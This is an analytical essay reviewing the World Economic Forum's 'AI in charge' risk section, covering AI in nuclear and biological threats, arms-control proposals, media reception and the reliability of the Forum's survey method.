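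The Forum also claims that AI could erode strategic stability. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and submarines provide much of it because they are hard to find. AI might help find them through better sensors and analysis, but not through the "AI-enabled launch systems" that the Forum blames, since launching faster doesn't reveal where a submarine is. The danger, which Parke explains more clearly, is that a country that expects to lose its hidden weapons may use them early in a conflict. Parke's article therefore supports the Forum's warning about stability well, although the Forum cites it for the supposed benefit.

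Governments mostly answer these worries by promising to keep a human in charge of any launch. In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, Waslekar (2025) writes that none of the five largest nuclear powers says it uses AI in its launch command systems. Waslekar calls this true but misleading, because they do use AI to detect threats and select targets. A president who sees only what the software has picked out still makes the decision, but does not control the evidence behind it. Parke adds that people are poor at supervising automated systems, citing a 2017 study by the psychologist John Hawley.

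A government might have a reason to give up some control, because an enemy may doubt threats made by human leaders, who can lose their nerve. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable for this reason. A voluntary promise to keep humans in control is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

Governments have made more promises about human control of nuclear weapons since 2024, but they have not agreed on a treaty. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a UN committee approved a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, the United Nations reported, but China did not. *U.S.,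 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that day.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly and voluntarily promised in 2022 to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, but they wouldn't support a UN text that demanded it. The four nuclear powers' votes don't mean that they want machines to launch missiles.

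### Biological weapons

Terrorists and criminals have rarely tried to use biological weapons, mostly because few know how to make them. In Box 2.7 of its report, the Forum warns that a combination of AI tools could remove this barrier. Chatbots could supply knowledge and help with laboratory work, while specialised design tools could make a biological agent more dangerous. Anyone with an internet connection can use many of these systems, so the Forum expects the threat to come from a wide range of people with no technical training.

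Making a biological weapon takes more than knowledge, however. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which the Forum cites in an endnote, had money and trained scientists in the 1990s and still failed to produce an effective one. Laboratory skills are hard to learn from text, so a model can do very well on a biology exam without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

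But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate.

The models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. This is the developer's precautionary judgement, not a laboratory result, but it means nobody should apply the 2025 findings to today's models without a new trial. Hong and colleagues studied novices using general-purpose models, so their results don't show how much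 AI would help a trained biologist or what specialised design tools could add. The Forum's claim that non-experts could soon make such weapons remains unproven. The trial made it look weaker, but newer models may have made it stronger again.

### Mutual restraint between rival powers

The Forum's main remedy for the military dangers is mutual restraint, which it defines as an agreement between parties with dangerous capabilities not to use them. It wants states to restrict AI in lethal weapons and nuclear decisions, so that no one escalates by accident. As in other arms races, both sides would be safer if both held back, but each fears being the only one to do so. An agreement therefore usually needs a way to check that each side is complying.

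The Forum's remedy conflicts with its own account of the problem. "AI in charge" says that rivals would find the development of AI-enabled launch systems almost impossible to detect. If that is right, it would also be almost impossible to verify that nobody was developing them. Satellites can count missile silos, but removing a drone's need for human approval may take only a software update, which satellites couldn't see.

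Restraint looks most achievable for nuclear launch decisions, because no leader has much to gain from losing control of their country's arsenal. A government may keep a human in charge whether or not it trusts its rival. Restraint is harder with autonomous drones, since they offer a battlefield advantage, especially when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator. For biological weapons, restraint between powers does little to stop a small group acting alone. The Forum seems to recognise this when it treats pathogens as a "weakest link" problem, in which one badly secured laboratory can endanger everyone.

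The Forum also suggests agreements among small groups of countries, which would avoid the veto that has slowed the Geneva talks. In the 1990s, supporters of a landmine ban similarly negotiated a treaty outside the UN's consensus process. The treaty greatly reduced the use of landmines, but China, Russia and the United States never joined. If those three also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries that matter most.

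This makes direct talks between Washington and Beijing especially important. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. A Voice of America report that month said no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Even if the leaders did agree to this, it might not rule out much, since humans were involved in the decisions that Maven supported.

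According to Axios, the United States announced a more modest step after an earlier summit, in September 2026: a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This step may prove more useful. In Payne's simulations, a player could not prove that an attack had been an accident. A working channel wouldn't provide proof either, but it would let a government quickly say that an attack was an accident, before the other side had decided how to respond.

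## How was the outlook received, and how far can its method be trusted?

"AI in charge" got little attention when the World Economic Forum published the Global Risks Report 2024 on 10 January, a few days before its Davos meeting. Many headlines that day mentioned AI, but mostly because the report ranked misinformation as the top risk over the next two years.

### Coverage in January 2024

Chan's (2024) Associated Press article, *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*, led with false information and then turned to climate change. It listed the main environmental risks of the next ten years but did not mention that AI ranked sixth. Eco-Business' *WEF says world faces 'gloomy outlook' as AI, climate threats rise* focused on climate, elections and the possible end of development in poorer countries.

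The most misleading headline was Tech Newsday's *AI is the greatest global risk in 2024* (2024). Respondents ranked extreme weather first for 2024 and put AI as a risk in its own right near the bottom of the two-year list.

A few outlets did report the ten-year outlook. Stickings's *World at risk of catastrophe as war, tech and climate collide*, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reported AI's rise from 29th in the near term to 6th over the decade. It highlighted the military fears that machines would choose targets and that militant groups would get new malware and biological weapons. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade (2024), a British trade body, also noted that AI ranked low in the near term and much higher over the decade. Neither mentioned the concentration of ownership, which takes up much of "AI in charge".

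The publishers hardly mentioned the Forum's concern about who owns the chips and the models either, and it was absent from both the press release and the launch press conference. The release called for quick "guardrails" on the most disruptive new risks and gave one example, agreements on the use of AI in conflict decisions. According to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan stressed disinformation and cybersecurity at the launch, while John Scott of Zurich suggested global standards for AI-generated content.

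Some of the reaction was hostile. The American conservative outlet The Blaze mocked the survey for placing misinformation and weather above war, and described the respondents as elites out of touch with ordinary people (*World Economic Forum ranks weather and 'misinformation' as greatest global risks*, 2024). It also quoted Elon Musk, who wrote that by misinformation the Forum "means anything that conflicts with its agenda". The article mostly attacked the Forum's politics, but its complaint about war deserves an answer, which later surveys help to provide.

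AI researchers, policy institutes and academics appear to have published almost nothing about "AI in charge". The section contained no new data or experiments to dispute, and people who study AI risk had more detailed work to read, so the lack of response isn't evidence for or against its argument.

The closest thing to an expert response came from Benjamin Larsen, who led the World Economic Forum's work on AI. The Forum published his comments in an article co-written by Sophie Heading, one of the report's three core authors. Larsen repeated the worries about market concentration and accidental escalation but was more hopeful about diplomacy, citing the declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain and that year's talks between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Heading didn't discuss the AI section in the article, and public comments on that section by the other two core authors, Ellissa Cavaciuti-Wishart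 and Kevin Kohler, are hard to find.

### Who answers the survey, and what do they know?

The respondents come from what the World Economic Forum calls its "extensive network" and are not a random sample of any population, so the results reflect the views of the people who answered, not those of the world's experts in general. The Forum also asks each respondent about every risk on the list. A banker rates AI and coral reefs as well as debt, and the banker's score for AI counts as much as an AI researcher's.

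Asking a broad group has some merit. Specialists can exaggerate the importance of their own subject, and individual mistakes tend to cancel out in an average, but only if people make different mistakes. Respondents who know little about AI have probably read many of the same articles about it, so they may all err in the same direction.

The scores are precise enough to support some comparisons. The ten-year ratings for AI have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the 1,310 or so people who answered were a random sample, the margin of error on the average would be about 0.08 points either way (1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √1,310). The gap of 0.4 points between AI in 6th place (5.3) and the risk in 11th (4.9) is too large to be chance, but it spans five places, so neighbouring risks are on average only 0.08 points apart, which is no more than the margin of error.

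The larger uncertainty comes from who was invited and when. The two-year score for geoeconomic confrontation fell from 5.3 in the 2023 edition to 3.9 in the 2024 edition, when a different group of people answered in a different mood. That 1.4-point drop is more than three times the gap between 6th and 11th place, although governments were still using trade as a weapon.

Rikard Lundgren, writing on the website duke.lu about the 2025 edition, called the method "unusually ill suited" to a changing environment. He criticized the Forum for working from restrictive assumptions and leaving other tools of risk analysis unused, though he didn't object to the calculations or the logical structure. The criticism seems right for AI, which has a single broad entry on a list the Forum writes in advance.

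### Do the rankings follow the news?

Some of the best criticism comes from Zurich, one of the two companies that helped to produce the 2024 report. In *Misperceptions of Risk*, Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024) compared the survey with other data on infectious disease. Infectious disease ranked 6th in the 2022 survey, during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2024 it ranked 23rd among risks for the next two years and 19th for the next ten, although the other data showed that the risk of an epidemic had stayed roughly flat. People had stopped worrying because the last pandemic was fading.

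Earlier editions show the same pattern. Infectious disease ranked only tenth by impact in the 2020 edition, published as the coronavirus was starting to spread, and first in 2021, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). Heires (2021) reported that the Forum itself warned readers of the 2021 edition against the "trap of planning for the last crisis".

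The Forum's record on pandemics is mixed. Emilio Granados Franco, then its head of global risks, pointed out that the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last outbreak, according to GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*. Pandemics had also ranked among the top five risks for severity in 2007 and 2008, though lower for likelihood. A government that set its budget by each year's ranking would still have cut pandemic spending at the wrong time.

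The record on war and trade is weaker. *The Global Risks Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) admits that respondents two years earlier had "overlooked" armed conflict as a leading two-year risk, even though Russia had already invaded Ukraine. In the 2025 edition, armed conflict was the top risk for the year ahead. The Blaze's complaint about war therefore looks fairer now than it did in January 2024, although respondents for the 2024 edition did rank armed conflict 5th over two years.

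Geoeconomic confrontation is a clearer test. It ranked 14th in the 2024 edition's outlook to 2026. In April 2025, well within that period, Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The risk rose to 9th in the 2025 edition and, after the tariffs, to 1st in the 2026 edition. The 2023 respondents, who had ranked it 3rd, were more accurate than those who answered a year later.

However, it is easy to attribute too much of a change in rank to the news. The World Economic Forum suggests that the ten-year rank of armed conflict jumped from 24th to 7th between 2010 and 2011 partly because the Syrian civil war began in March 2011. But the 2011 edition came out that January, so its respondents answered before the war began.

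Changes in the questions also make the surveys harder to compare. Respondents could name up to five risks likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, but only one for 2025. The Forum also widened "interstate armed conflict" to include civil wars, coups and terrorism. It nevertheless reports that armed conflict climbed from 8th to 1st, as if the questions had stayed the same.

Looking back over 20 editions, the World Economic Forum found that long-term views of technological risks were among the most volatile, partly because many of the entries are new. The 2006 list included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. But concern about technology in general is older than ChatGPT. "Adverse tech advances" ranked 8th on the ten-year list in 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

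Scott and colleagues want organisations to check perceptions against data. That works well for epidemics, which have a long history, but much less well for the most extreme AI risks. There are records of outages and cyberattacks, but no past AI takeovers or AI-triggered wars from which to calculate a rate, so the survey's results on these risks can't be corrected in the way Zurich proposes.

### Does the Forum make predictions?

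The Forum answers much of this criticism by saying that it measures perceptions. In the preface to the 2026 edition, it writes that the report "does not offer predictions" but describes a range of possible futures so that leaders can prevent the worst of them. A warning may therefore look wrong later because people acted on it and prevented the outcome.

This defence works well for the written scenarios but less well for the rankings, because nobody can estimate the "likely impact" of a risk over ten years without forecasting. The World Economic Forum also wrote in its 2025 edition that the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan had "validated" respondents' long-term fears of conflict. If the Forum takes credit when a highly ranked risk comes true, it should accept some blame when a low-ranked one does.

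Peter Giger, Zurich's chief risk officer, offered a more relaxed view on the Forum's podcast Radio Davos in January 2024. He said that short-term worries change more than long-term ones and that every generation thinks it has the worst outlook. He also expected interest in AI to fade after the initial excitement, with the real risks arriving later as the technology spread through the economy. That would be a sensible reason to rate AI low over two years and high over ten, though the survey can't show whether respondents reasoned this way.

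### AI in the 2025 and 2026 editions

AI's position has hardly moved since 2024:

| Edition | Respondents | AI over two years | AI over ten years | Main discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | 29th of 34 | 6th | "AI in charge" |
| 2025 | Over 900 | 31st of 33 | 6th | Within sections on polarisation and biotechnology |
| 2026 | Over 1,300 | 30th of 33 | 5th | "AI at large" |

The 2024 result is unlikely to have been a fluke caused by excitement over ChatGPT, because AI's ten-year rank was similar in all three surveys. The surveys aren't independent confirmations, though, since the Forum drew on the same network each time. It is also a little odd that AI is still near the bottom of the two-year list, given that the 2024 list covered the period to 2026 and the 2026 list covers the period to 2028. Compared with other risks, respondents see the danger from AI as about as far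 away as they did in 2024.

Another question in the World Economic Forum's 2026 edition gives a different impression. Respondents could choose only one risk for the current year, and AI ranked 8th, with 4% choosing it, or roughly 50 people. A small group of very worried respondents can lift a risk into the top ten on this question, but has little effect on a two-year score that averages everyone's ratings.

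Business leaders have become more worried about AI in the near term. The World Economic Forum reports that in its separate poll of executives, AI was among the five biggest national threats in three countries in the 2024 edition and in 20 countries in the 2026 edition. AI ranked first in three of those 20.

The 2025 edition had no follow-up to "AI in charge". It discussed AI mainly as a source of false content and as a tool that could speed up both useful and dangerous biology. The 2026 edition returned to the subject with "AI at large", which describes the 2024 section as being about market concentration, inequality and conflict. The new section keeps the military part but replaces most of the market argument with a discussion of jobs and the loss of purpose people might feel if AI replaced them at work.

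The World Economic Forum cites both a forecast net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and a warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. These figures do not really conflict, because the first, which comes from the Forum's own employment research, includes the effects of the green transition and ageing populations. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI alone.

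"AI at large" improves on the 2024 section's brief mention of loss of control. It describes a "creeping, structural shift of power" as AI systems take over tasks in the economy and government, and says that companies using AI to develop AI may stop understanding their own systems. The Forum also discusses the weaknesses of human supervision in war, such as officers relying too heavily on what the software shows them.

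The owners, by contrast, have almost disappeared from the 2026 section, where they appear mainly as the people who would collect the profits from automation. The section replaces the 2024 ideas of licences and an AI version of the UN climate panel with retraining, social protection and minimum safety standards. This shift need not mean that concentration has become less dangerous, because different authors may have found different problems interesting. Mark Elsner and Grace Atkinson had replaced the 2024 core team by the 2025 edition, which the Forum produced without Marsh McLennan and Zurich.

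### How other surveys compare

The United Nations published a Global Risk Report in July 2025, based on answers from more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks. The UN asked how important each risk was and, unlike the Forum, how well prepared international institutions were. It found that misinformation was among the risks for which the world was least ready. This partly supports the Forum's most publicised result, but the surveys used different questions, so the UN's ranking can't be used to check AI's 6th place in the Forum's.

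Katja Grace and colleagues ran a more useful survey in the same autumn as the Forum's 2023 round. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and they asked for probabilities, which the Forum did not. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among the nearer dangers, false information worried them most, as it did the Forum's respondents.

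These results suggest that specialists don't dismiss what worried the Forum's respondents. But specialists aren't necessarily reliable forecasters. The typical researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, the typical answer was 10%. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.
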